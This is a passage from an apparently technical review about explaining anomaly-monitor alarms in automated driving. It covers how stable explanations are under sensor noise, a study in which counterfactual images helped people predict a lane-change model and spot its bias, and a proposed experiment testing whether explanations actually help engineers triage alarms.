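An explanation should also stay the same when the input barely changes. If a monitor attributes an alarm to sideways speed in one window and to the gap ahead 0.04 seconds later, an engineer can't do much with either explanation. Li and colleagues prove that a small disturbance can change their anomaly score by at most a fixed multiple of the disturbance's size, but the attribute that contributes most can still change. If two attributes contribute 0.50 and 0.49, a tiny change can swap their order while the score stays almost constant. A practical test is to add realistic sensor noise to each flagged window and count how often the main reason changes. A stable explanation can still be wrong, since a monitor that attributed every alarm to sideways speed would pass this test.

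The most direct test of an explanation is whether people do better with it than without it. Zablocki (2025) reports an experiment with a model that decides from a camera image whether a car can move into the left lane. One group of 20 people received no explanations, and another 20 received counterfactuals, which are altered images that show what would change the model's answer.

| | Without explanations | With counterfactuals |
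| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted the model's answer on new images | 52% | 70% |
| Noticed the model's bias | 0% | 65% |

The result for finding the bias is more impressive, because 13 of 20 people found it with help and nobody did without. The groups were small, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. Trials of CW-Net, the planner that acts through named concepts, also found that explanations helped safety drivers predict what the car would do.

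Predicting what a model will do is a different task from handling a monitor's alarms. An engineer has to decide whether an alarm is real, what caused it and whether to retrain the function, replace a sensor or change a rule. A suitable experiment would give one group of engineers the alarms alone, a second group the alarms with their explanations, and a third group the alarms with explanations taken from other alarms. If the third group did as well as the second, the explanations would be making engineers more confident without informing them. The experiment should also count how often a convincing explanation leads engineers to dismiss a correct alarm, since that would reduce detection even if the monitor missed nothing.
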